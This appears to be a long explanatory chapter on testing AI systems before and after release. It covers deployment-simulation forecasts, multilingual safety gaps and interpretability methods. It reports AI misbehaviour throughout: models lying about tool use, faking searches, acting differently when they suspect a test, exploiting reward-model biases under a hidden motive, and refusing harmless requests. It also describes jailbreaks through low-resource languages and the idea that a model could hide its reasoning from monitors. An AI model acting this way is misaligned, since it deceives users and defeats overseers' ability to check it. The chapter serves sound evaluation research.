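The simulation predicted almost exactly that the rate of lying about tools would triple. Its least accurate forecast, in the last row, was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. At a billion replies a day, the developer would have expected 17,000 cases and got 352,000.

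A forecast is useful only if it beats simpler ones, and the simplest is that the new model will behave like the last. Deployment Simulation did better than this for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse, so the registered test did not support the claim that it is more accurate. It did better than estimates from the Challenging Prompts on six behaviours out of nine. With the April forecasts, its advantage over those estimates was clearly statistically significant (p = 0.006). After the team knew the outcomes, it corrected an error that had made the Challenging Prompts estimates look worse than they were, and the advantage became only narrowly significant (p = 0.047). To the team's credit, both corrections it made at that stage made its own method look worse.

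OpenAI puts more weight on behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the changes a developer most needs to know about. The simulation beat the no-change assumption in eight of these 11 cases. But the comparison favours the simulation, because assuming no change is wrong by definition for these behaviours, and nobody can identify them before release. A better argument for the method is that it predicted the direction of change well. Across three releases, it got the direction right in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of disallowed content changed by that much, compared with seven for the Challenging Prompts.

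To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 using conversations from its own time in service. Because the users' messages came from the right period, any remaining error had to come from the simulation itself, for example from tools that behaved differently. The simulation turned out to be the main source of the largest errors. Without its errors, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. OpenAI had generated the replies with different software from what it uses to serve ChatGPT, and has since fixed this. The next forecasts should therefore be more accurate, and outsiders can check whether they are if OpenAI publishes them.

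Calculator hacking is also the best example of the method finding a new kind of misalignment. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a later audit of simulated conversations showed that the method would have caught it before release. OpenAI knew of no other new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT during the period, so this success is a single case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

The audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. The registered threshold for that test was about one in 35,000 replies, assuming the audit notices anything that occurs at least ten times in the sample. In the imagined assistant, a new misbehaviour just below that threshold would occur more than 28,000 times a day.

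Replaying real conversations reduced evaluation awareness to about the level of ordinary use. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly 100% of traditional tests. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. A new model has to continue conversations in which an older model wrote the previous replies, and it might notice the change of style. In the forecasts for GPT-5.4, which continued conversations with GPT-5.2, the new model's reasoning rarely mentioned being in a test. It did so 2.7 times per 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 in real use.

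### Replaying the work of agents

An agent's work is harder to replay than a chat. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and the files will have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They took about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with a coding agent that ran on GPT-5.4 and replayed them with GPT-5.5. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. To measure realism, they showed a judge the real ending of a session beside a simulated one and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator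 had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Simulating GPT-5.4 on its own past sessions also produced rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more in most categories, but they do not compare that forecast with what happened afterwards. All the sessions came from OpenAI's own staff, and the team used only those for which it had the complete code. Simulating an email agent that works in strangers' inboxes would require imitating a far larger environment.

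Deployers have begun to use simpler versions. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests changes to its customer service agents in batches of 100 simulated conversations, each of which takes less than ten minutes. These tests caught failed tool calls and a server that lacked the component for reading them. Nubank replaces any tool that could change something, such as a customer's account, with a stand-in that returns invented responses. It therefore learns whether the agent asks for the right action, but not what the bank's systems would do next. Nubank still relies on results with live customers to decide what to deploy.

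### Testing from outside the company

Hardly anyone but the developer can replay real ChatGPT conversations, because they are private. Williams and colleagues tested a substitute by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The resulting estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Replaying the public conversations also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method is accurate enough for rough comparisons but not for certification.

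Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which the judges used to detect misbehaviour such as stating doubtful facts as certain. Without that reasoning, the average error on such misbehaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, although the difference was not statistically significant. WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT, so it may work less well for other companies' models.

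*The Watchtower Imperative* argues that developers' own evaluations can't ensure safety because the companies have a commercial interest in releasing their models. OpenAI did publish a registered test that its method failed, which is some evidence against the strongest version of this view. But the company chose the behaviours, wrote the judges' instructions and held all the data. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published by the OECD's AI policy site, lists voluntary agreements under which an American government centre tests models from five companies before release. To run a test like OpenAI's, the centre would need the conversations as well as the model, or at least the right to run its own judges on them inside the company.

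### What past traffic leaves out

OpenAI states that Deployment Simulation can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. For the imagined assistant, such a behaviour could occur up to 5,000 times a day. The samples from the three earlier models contained about 200,000 conversations each, so a behaviour exactly at the limit would appear only once per sample on average.

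The rate in the painkiller claim is far below this limit, since ten overdoses a day is one in 100 million messages. But the developer could replay just the conversations about painkillers. The assistant receives a million such messages a day, so the 300,000 clean tests the claim requires amount to about seven hours of past traffic. The questions would be in the words that parents and patients actually used. Somebody would still have to grade the answers, and the sample would miss any overdose recommended in a conversation about something else. Williams and colleagues suggest a more general version, in which the developer samples risky conversations more often and then corrects for this statistically. This approach could be combined with the methods for forecasting extreme values, which also need test questions that resemble real ones.

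Replay also relies on next month's users resembling last month's. In the earlier example, a new setting that supplied 1% of the assistant's messages almost doubled its daily failures, and a forecast from older traffic would have missed the increase. Changes in traffic caused only modest errors in OpenAI's study, but each model in that study replaced a similar one in the same product within a few months. Williams and colleagues caution that this result is not evidence about larger changes in what a model can do, and suggest using the most recent conversations available.

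The study left out conversations that had attached files or came from business accounts, and all traffic from products that deployers build on OpenAI's models. The forecasts therefore don't cover a bank's chatbot or a hospital's triage aid. A hospital that has never used such an aid also has no past conversations to replay. Where there are conversations to replay, few will be in languages that are rarely used in the product.

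The method tests only a single reply, so it can't show how a user would respond to the new model over time. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. But if a new model slowly encouraged people to depend on it, the old conversations would contain none of that history. This could explain why the real rate of encouraging emotional reliance was three times the forecast, although the team attributes most of its large errors to the simulated environment. Developers will have to follow users after release to find harms that build up over months.

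### What adversarial testing still has to do

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. If it would be catastrophic, testers have to search for it deliberately, so OpenAI presents Deployment Simulation as a complement to adversarial testing rather than a replacement. Testers also have to search for failures when a model gains a tool that earlier models lacked, because nobody has yet asked the assistant to do what the tool makes possible. Replayed conversations also lack the attacks people will invent for the new model, since they include only those tried on the old one.

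Adversarial testers also have to look for deception that a judge might miss. Several of the judges rely on the model's written reasoning to notice, for instance, that it doubted a fact it presented as true. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. Testers who set up a test themselves know what the model was told and which files it opened, so they can catch a false statement without relying on the model's reasoning.

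A search of this kind that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. Bengio and colleagues point out that the results depend on who the testers are, how many rounds of attack they attempt and what tools the model has. None of the four models gave unsafe answers about extremism in response to the Challenging Prompts, yet all four gave some in real use, at rates from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies. Finding a failure also doesn't show how often users will encounter it.

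Artificial scenarios also bring back the problem of evaluation awareness, since the model may recognise them as tests and behave well for that reason. Testers can reduce this risk by adding the dangerous situation to a real conversation, keeping its typing errors and changes of subject, and altering only what the test requires. To test the email agent, for example, they could copy an ordinary mailbox, with the owner's permission, and hide a malicious instruction among the messages.

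## Testing across languages and cultures

A developer who replays last month's conversations will find few in Somali or Yoruba, although people who write in those languages also ask about drug doses. Developers also rarely do safety training in languages other than English, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a guide from an industry body for AI developers. Most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the more than 7,000 languages that people speak.

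In the best-known test on this subject, from late 2023, researchers translated harmful requests into low-resource languages (those with little text available for training). The translated requests got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with under 1% in English. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar test on a newer and much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 prompts in English, but gave 35 unsafe answers (9.3%) to 375 prompts in five other languages. The prompts and models differed between the two tests, so the fall from 79% to 9.3% is only a rough sign of progress.

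An overall failure rate can hide a gap of this kind. Suppose the imagined assistant fails on one message in a million, except in one language that supplies 1% of its traffic, where it fails ten times as often. Its overall rate, in failures per million messages, is then

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09

This is only 9% higher than if the assistant did equally well in every language. The developer would see 1,090 failures a day instead of 1,000, and could easily put the difference down to a change in users' habits. But anyone who writes in that language faces ten times the risk.

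### Misreading, failing to refuse, and failing to filter

When an assistant helps with a harmful request in Somali that it would refuse in English, there are three possible faults. The model may have misinterpreted the request, it may have identified the harm but failed to refuse, or the separate classifier that screens messages may have missed a request it would have blocked in English. Developers need to know which fault occurred, because training the model on more Somali text might fix the misinterpretation but would not improve the classifier.

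Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, found good evidence of misreading. He gave four small open-weight models the same 100 harmful requests in English and Somali, and later added 50 harmless questions in Somali.

| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Unclear reply in Somali | Complied in Somali | Helpful on harmless Somali questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 7% | 81% | 12% | 2% |
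| Aya-23-8B | 83% | 5% | 91% | 4% | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96% | 25% | 71% | 4% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 60% | 30% | 10% | 32% |

Refusals fell by 40 to 93 percentage points from English to Somali, but for three of the models, most of the Somali replies were incoherent, off the subject or in the wrong language, and would have been no use to a criminal. Aya complied with 17% of the harmful requests in English and 4% in Somali. Three of the models could hardly answer even harmless questions in Somali, which explains these results.

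Gemma was by far the best at Somali, and it wrote all nine of the harmful answers that Dahir judged to be coherent Somali. A model that improves at a language without further safety training may therefore become more dangerous when using it.

Poor comprehension can also make a model look safer than it is. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), Aya 101 had a harmful-answer rate 35 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English, but the model understood little of the Yoruba. GPT-4o Mini gave harmful answers more often in Yoruba (41%) than in English (18%). Testers need to include harmless questions, as Dahir did, to tell incomprehension from caution.

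*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) looked for the second fault, in which a model recognises harm but fails to act on it. The study tested three small open-weight models in 23 languages. On average, they refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten languages with the most text on the web, but 43.9% in the six with the least, which included Swahili, Burmese and Yoruba. The models refused only about 10% of harmless requests in those six languages.

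The researchers then recorded the numbers that each model computes internally as it reads a request. They averaged these numbers separately for harmful and harmless requests in the ten common languages, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction that represents harmfulness. They could then score any new request by how far its numbers lay in that direction. In most languages, a harmful request had at least an 85% chance of scoring higher than a harmless one, sometimes even where the model seldom refused. Harmful and harmless requests in a language such as Swahili or Burmese would have scored alike if the models had not registered harm in that language.

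However, harmful requests scored lower in the rare languages, so fewer reached the level at which the models usually refuse. When the researchers pushed the models' internal numbers towards harmfulness, the models refused more often. The researchers used this finding to develop a fix that sets a threshold for each language from only 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. It raised refusals of harmful requests from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless ones from 9.8% to 12.7%.

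The models still answered some harmful requests, for different reasons. In Gemma, the detector had mistaken 94% of these requests for harmless ones. In Qwen, it had caught 68% of them, but the model answered even after the push. So the paper's title is too sweeping for some of its results, although Aziz and colleagues show that many of these failures can't come from a complete lack of information about harm.

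Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, came to a bleaker conclusion. They computed the difference between harmful and harmless requests in English, called it r_en, and computed the same difference, r_L, in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. The share of the English signal that survives in another language is

retained share = (r_en · r_L)/(r_en · r_en)

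where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding up the results. In nearly every combination of model and language, the share was below 10%, and in some it was negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%.

The two results may be compatible, even though the papers' titles seem to conflict. If the signal shrinks to a tenth of its English size, harmful requests can still score slightly higher than harmless ones. A detector with a lower threshold could then separate them, but the model's own refusals would fail because they depend on a strong signal. Aziz and colleagues also used ten pooled languages as their reference point, while Oppong and colleagues used English alone. Both teams studied models with fewer than ten billion weights, and large commercial models may work differently.

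Safety filters also miss more harmful text in some languages than in others. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open systems in 11 languages on hateful statements that contain no slurs or explicit insults. One filter, PolyGuard, missed 0.7% of these statements in English, 15.9% in Arabic and 40.0% in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, although its developers had trained it in all three languages. Another, Qwen3Guard-8B, missed 8.6% in English, 63.4% in Arabic and 77.1% in romanised Hindi. It was much better than a smaller version at telling hateful statements from similar but harmless ones in the other nine languages, but barely better in Arabic and romanised Hindi, so the larger version had a wider gap between languages. These filters are designed to judge requests to a chatbot, so the hate-speech test fell outside their intended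 task. The researchers also have ties to a company that builds safety systems.

A single accuracy figure can hide misses like these. If 50 of 1,000 Arabic messages are harmful, a filter that flags nothing is still 95% accurate. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that several filters raise few false alarms in languages other than English partly because they flag too little. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which a filter treats non-Latin script itself as a sign of danger. It reports missed harm and false alarms separately across languages, which makes both errors visible.

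Training in the right languages seems to help. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. They gave six open-weight models two fixed replies, one that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or declined, and recorded which reply each model assigned a higher probability. In five languages that are almost absent from the usual training, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, the models favoured agreement 11 to 36 percentage points more often than in widely used languages.

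Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M had extra training in some of the less common languages, and the gap almost disappeared in those languages. It returned in the five languages this training left out, where Sarvam-M had the largest gap of all. The gap was no smaller on dangerous topics. For Qwen 2.5, it was 18.2 points on neutral topics and 19.8 on topics such as illegal activities. Choosing between two fixed replies is not the same as writing one, but the pattern is what one would expect if safety training carries over only weakly to languages it does not cover.

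### Why some studies find small gaps and others large ones

The government institutes that tested agents for fraud and data leaks had earlier run a joint exercise on languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes their tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages, including French, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The full set had about 700 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. The institutes produced more than 6,000 new translations of these prompts, which native speakers checked, and people graded the models' answers.

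In every language, the results were within about 10 to 15% of those in English. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. On privacy, results were worse in English than in other languages, about 8% below the best language for one model and 14% below for the other.

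Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, reports a much larger gap. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has about two million speakers.

Some of this difference comes from the languages. Igala barely appears in the text collections researchers use, while most of the languages in the joint exercise are well represented. The choice of model also matters. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), which tested 14 models in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, Gemini 2.5 Flash's results dropped more than any other model's when the test went beyond English.

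The prompts and the scoring also differ. Faruna's English requests were blunt, whereas the West African ones put similar requests in a local cultural setting, so the comparison mixes the effects of language and framing. Faruna's study counted refusals with a program that looked for English phrases such as "I cannot" and would probably have missed a refusal in Hausa. The institutes counted acceptable answers, which need not be refusals. Faruna's study also had only 14 prompts per language, so each answer moves the result by about seven percentage points. The study is a good reason to test these languages properly, but its percentages are too rough to compare with those of the joint exercise.

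Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separated such influences with a method from educational testing. A pupil may get an exam question wrong because the pupil is weak, because the question is hard, or because its wording puts one group at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues treated models as the pupils and harmful prompts as the questions, and fitted this equation to 1.9 million answers in ten languages:

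chance of a safe answer = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here θ is the model's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the language. The term β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the language's general difficulty, and τ is any extra difficulty the prompt has in that language. The factor α reflects how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ turns the total into a probability.

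Of 61 configurations of commercial models tested, 22 did worst in English, including every configuration of xAI's Grok and of DeepSeek. Grok gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Only 2.2% of Grok's replies showed incomprehension, so that does not explain the difference. OpenAI's models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as expected. A developer therefore can't assume that English is the safest language or that a rival's results will apply to its own model.

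Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ, but a few errors mattered a great deal. One translation changed a request to hot-wire a car into a request to warm it, which is harmless to answer.

Evidence on newer models is mixed but more encouraging. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares leading open models in up to 59 languages and finds that results in English do not predict results in other languages. Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS gave unsafe answers to about 1% or less of harmful prompts in every part of the comparison. But GPT-OSS-20B also refused 32% to 45% of harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones. Qwen3.5-27B was one of the few models that stayed safe on a standard set of harmful prompts without refusing so many harmless requests.

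In *AIR-BENCH Live*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores in all four languages, but only because the companies' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. This is a good result for the filters, but it doesn't show how the models would behave if a prompt got through, which is why the Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. The other 12 models scored about 0.03 lower across all languages combined than in English, on a scale from 0 to 1. The combined score includes the English prompts, so the gap between English and the other three languages is larger. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall, which implies about 0.49 in the other three languages.

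Anthropic's own tests have covered more languages over time. *Claude 4 1 System Card*, the report published with Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025, covers single answers in English only. *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of the system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences across seven tested languages, including Arabic. Those seven leave out many of the languages in which researchers have found large gaps.

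### Checking the judge in each language

The measured gap between languages can depend on who grades the answers. In the joint exercise, both people and a language model graded them. The two disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. The disagreement in Japanese was larger than the gap between English and the other languages. The published results used the human grades, but a developer who relied on the model's grades alone could have missed a real gap or reported one that did not exist.

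The judge's most common mistake was to accept a harmful answer because it included a warning. In one example, a user had a lock of hair from a named person and asked about running a DNA test on it. The model explained what the test requires and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because of that advice, while the human grader rejected it because the details encouraged the user to go ahead. In Cantonese, the judge also accepted answers that encouraged harmful ideas if they contained no detailed steps.

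A judge that misses a larger share of dangerous answers in one language makes the assistant look safer in that language. Suppose the assistant gives dangerous answers to 2% of test prompts in both English and Telugu, and the judge catches 80% of them in English but 50% in Telugu. The measured rates will be 1.6% and 1.0%, and the developer may conclude that Telugu needs less attention. To correct for this, someone who reads Telugu has to grade a sample by hand.

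High agreement with people on an easy sample isn't enough to show that a judge is reliable. Dahir's judge matched his own labels in all 74 cases he compared, but he points out that most were formulaic refusals or obvious nonsense. Zhang and colleagues' judge agreed with people on at least 93% of 300 answers. However, native speakers read only the Chinese, Thai and Bengali answers, and for other foreign languages the graders relied on Google Translate. The most useful check would focus on answers that begin with a warning and then help anyway.

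Politeness norms also affect refusals. Vij and colleagues note that in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid flat refusals, which would seem impolite. A judge looking for "I can't help with that" may misread a tactful change of subject.

Human graders do not always provide a firm standard either. Sabadin and colleagues looked at how native speakers had labelled test sentences that experts had written to resemble hate speech but be harmless. Individual annotators called 55% of the French sentences hateful. When people disagree this much, test results should include the disagreement along with the score.

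### When the same answer is harmful in only one place

The correct grade for an answer can depend on where the user lives, even when the prompt and the answer are identical. In the joint exercise, testers wrote one prompt about T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* to see whether a model would help infringe copyright. The Canadian team graded the Cantonese answers with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. Eliot died in 1965, and his copyright in Canada expired at the start of 2016, so a model that supplies the poem there does not infringe copyright. In Britain, where copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death, the poem remains protected until the end of 2035.

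Testers can't reliably infer a user's country from their language. For example, the maximum dose printed on a painkiller packet may differ between two countries that share a language. A test in Spanish about that dose has to specify whether the user is in Spain or Mexico, and the grader has to check the answer against that country's packet.

Local conditions can also make an answer more dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a country with few controls on access to biological materials, where information that is low-risk elsewhere might really help an attacker.

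Customs can matter as much as laws, even among people who all speak English. Sabadin and colleagues describe earlier research in which software was up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Human annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told which dialect it was probably in. A word that is an insult from an outsider may be affectionate within a group, so a filter that checks only for the word will block posts by some of the people it is supposed to protect.

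Zhang and colleagues examined 30 well-translated prompts that had produced very different results from their English versions. Native speakers found a cultural or conceptual gap in 12 of them. Some referred to things like American Social Security numbers, and others sounded less threatening in the new language. The sample is too small to show how common the problem is. Local testers also find harms that a translated list of prompts would not cover. In an exercise that Singapore organised, more than 350 people from nine Asian countries got language models to produce over 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages.

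### Choosing the prompts, the languages and the numbers

Translated prompts make comparison easier because each has a counterpart in English, but the translations need checking, even in established collections. Native speakers who rated 945 translations for Zhang and colleagues found 40 poor or unintelligible. Prompts that native speakers write from scratch are better at revealing local harms, but without English equivalents, a difference in results may come from the prompts.

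Adapting a prompt to local life can make a model more or less likely to answer unsafely. In eight languages for which *How I Aligned Your Model* gives examples, adapted prompts drew more unsafe answers from one model, Apertus-8B, but in most of those languages they drew fewer from three others. A developer would do best to use checked translations to compare languages and prompts written by native speakers to find harms, and to report the two sets of results separately.

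No developer can test 7,000 languages in depth. The Frontier Model Forum suggests three tiers of testing, with full coverage for priority languages, basic coverage for a second group, and a minimum safety floor for low-resource languages. Priority would depend on the number of speakers, the variety of language families and scripts, and where attackers are active. Tests against deliberate misuse would cover more languages than the number of ordinary users would justify, since an attacker can choose any language. But languages with the least training data may also get the least testing, and how well they are tested depends largely on what the floor requires.

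A hundred prompts would be a low minimum, because by the rule of three, 100 answers without a failure in one category are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 3%. Suppose the assistant gets a million questions about painkillers a day, and 1% of them, or 10,000, are in one language. It could pass all 100 test questions in that language and still recommend up to 300 overdoses a day to the people who use it. To support a claim that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000, the developer would need 300,000 answers without a failure, which is as many painkiller questions as the assistant gets in that language in a month.

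Small samples can also make languages seem to differ when they don't. Sabadin and colleagues simulated a system with a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages. With 100 test cases per language, the best and worst languages differed by an average of 9.2 percentage points by chance. With 800 cases, the average difference was 3.3 points. The joint exercise had only 100 prompts for most kinds of harm, so a ranking of languages within one category could be largely noise. It also ran each prompt only once in most languages, and Zhang and colleagues found that models' answers vary more from one attempt to the next in low-resource languages.

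For these reasons, Sabadin and colleagues recommend publishing the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages together with the gap that chance alone would produce. They calculate that about 200 cases per language give an 80% chance of detecting a language that does 10 points worse than the others, and 800 give the same chance of detecting one that does 5 points worse. Each kind of harm needs that many cases, so testing five kinds in 50 languages with 800 cases each would mean grading 200,000 answers. The graders would have to know both the language and the subject.

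If a developer can't find such graders, it has no evidence for a safety claim. The painkiller claim covers only adults who write in English, but the assistant will probably still answer someone who asks in Igala about a dose.

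## Looking inside the model

Suppose the painkiller assistant answers 300,000 questions in English without recommending an overdose, and then somebody asks in Igala about a dose. How well the English record predicts the quality of that answer depends on how the model works out doses. It may represent the drug, the strength and the patient's age in the same way whatever the language, and work out the dose from that. Or it may have learned that certain English phrases go with certain numbers on English packets. Either method would pass the English tests, but only the first gives us much reason to trust the answer in Igala. A developer who can't tell which method the model uses has to test Igala separately.

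Separate testing takes much more work as use widens. The 53 kinds of task, 50 languages and four age groups in the earlier example make 10,600 combinations. Testing each to the standard of the painkiller claim would take about 3.2 billion answers without a failure. If the developer could show from the model's workings that language makes no difference, only 212 combinations would need testing, which would take about 64 million answers.

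Without such an account, it is risky to assume that good behaviour carries over. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a statement from Anthropic's interpretability researchers, says that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape the character of Claude models often change their behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Open-ended use was one of the original reasons for trying to understand models' internal computations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a founding paper of the field, in which Elhage and colleagues observed that developers and users were still discovering what a large model could do years after its training. They hoped to reconstruct a model's computations, much as a programmer works back from a compiled program to readable source code. If this approach, called mechanistic interpretability,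 worked, it might reveal problems before users ran into them.

### Probes

For every token it reads or writes, a language model computes long lists of numbers, one list after another as the text passes through its layers. Researchers call these lists activations, and anyone who has the model's weights can record them. A probe is a simple detector for one property of them. To build one, researchers collect activations from two sets of examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and find the weights w and the constant b that best separate the two sets in

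score = w · h + b

where h is the activation. The calculation is so cheap that a developer could run it on every message.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. For example, the models whose activations registered harm in Swahili requests answered them anyway. To test whether the information affects behaviour, researchers can use a method called steering, in which they add a direction to the activations or subtract it while the model is running, and see whether the behaviour changes.

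Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, built a probe that caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers in its tests. On the imagined assistant, a probe that also flagged 1% of honest answers would raise ten million false alarms a day. Probes also have to learn from labelled examples, and nobody can label the kinds of message that have not yet arrived. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has said he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs to new generations of models. He thinks that level of confidence might be possible for a well-studied model in a well-studied domain.

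Developers already use directions of this kind in safety reviews. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Reviewers compared the model's activations on two matched prompts, only one of which stated that the model was being tested, and used the difference as a direction for evaluation awareness. They then subtracted this direction from the model's activations during nine alignment tests. In six of them, the model had shown hardly any awareness to begin with. In the other three, signs of awareness became steadily rarer as the reviewers subtracted the direction more strongly. Testers can use this method to check whether a model behaves worse when it is less likely to treat a scenario as a test.

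### Splitting activity into features

Researchers have to decide in advance what a probe should look for. To find out what else is in the activations, they could try reading the network's units one at a time, but most units respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, explains that this overlap, called superposition, lets a network express more concepts than it has units.

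A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to take the mixture apart. It rewrites each activation as a sum:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. Training rewards the autoencoder for an accurate sum and penalises it for using many features at once, so nearly all the f's are zero for any one activation. Researchers then read the texts in which a feature is strongest and name it, or have another model name it. One feature that Anthropic found represents hedging or hesitating, whether literal or figurative. Researchers can also increase a feature's strength. When Anthropic did this with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

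Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model of the time, but believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the researchers had found about 3% of Sonnet's concepts. They can show that a concept is present by finding it, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

A more recent experiment suggests which concepts are likely to be missing. Anthropic's researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive. They first trained it on invented documents about a supposed Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases in the programs that score a model's answers during training. For example, the programs gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to answers that told people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on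 47 of these biases and conceal why. An AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as the auditor, and had to work out that the model's odd habits were all attempts to exploit known errors in the scoring.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave some of the auditors a sparse autoencoder they had trained on general text. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea behind the habits, and it did not reliably help. In an earlier version of the experiment, auditors had succeeded with an autoencoder whose training data included the invented documents. Training on such documents is less useful for discovering unforeseen problems, because a developer who knew which documents to include would already have a good idea of what was wrong.

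There is some dispute about whether the splitting is necessary. The company Goodfire reported in 2026 that single units are more readable than researchers had assumed. When it removed the weakest 92% of unit activations in one type of model, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%, and most units seemed to have one identifiable job. The reply from testingthewaters, as its title indicates, is that how hard a model is to interpret depends on the data. This seems the right concern for a widely used assistant, because a unit that has one clear job in a million ordinary texts may do something else in a text unlike any of them, and that difference would barely change an average over common cases. The 2.9% increase could be spread across all uses or concentrated in a few rare ones.

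### Tracing one answer

Features describe what is present at one point in the computation. With circuit tracing, researchers try to show how features connect a question to its answer. They estimate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the words the model wrote, then draw the strongest links as a graph. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with the feature for "capital" activates one for Austin.

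Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's automated tests found that the model sometimes ignored a tool's output without saying so. In one case, a user told it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the tool's different result. A hospital that connects a model to a dose calculator would want to know whether the model was concealing the discrepancy or whether there was a more ordinary explanation.

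The graph favoured a mundane explanation. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, before it called the tool. Both this early result and the tool's 492 influenced the model's reply, but the early result had more influence. This explanation also helps testers decide where else to look. If it is right, the behaviour should be most common in calculations simple enough for the model to complete before it calls the tool, and rarer in long ones. A tester can check that with a few hundred problems instead of sampling every kind of tool use.

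But a graph explains only one answer to one prompt. The assistant might reach the same answer to another prompt in a different way, so a developer can't infer from one graph how the assistant handles arithmetic in general. The links are estimates, and the graph can't include a concept if researchers have no feature for it. Amodei wrote in 2025 that researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and that he expected a model to contain millions.

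### Turning activations into sentences

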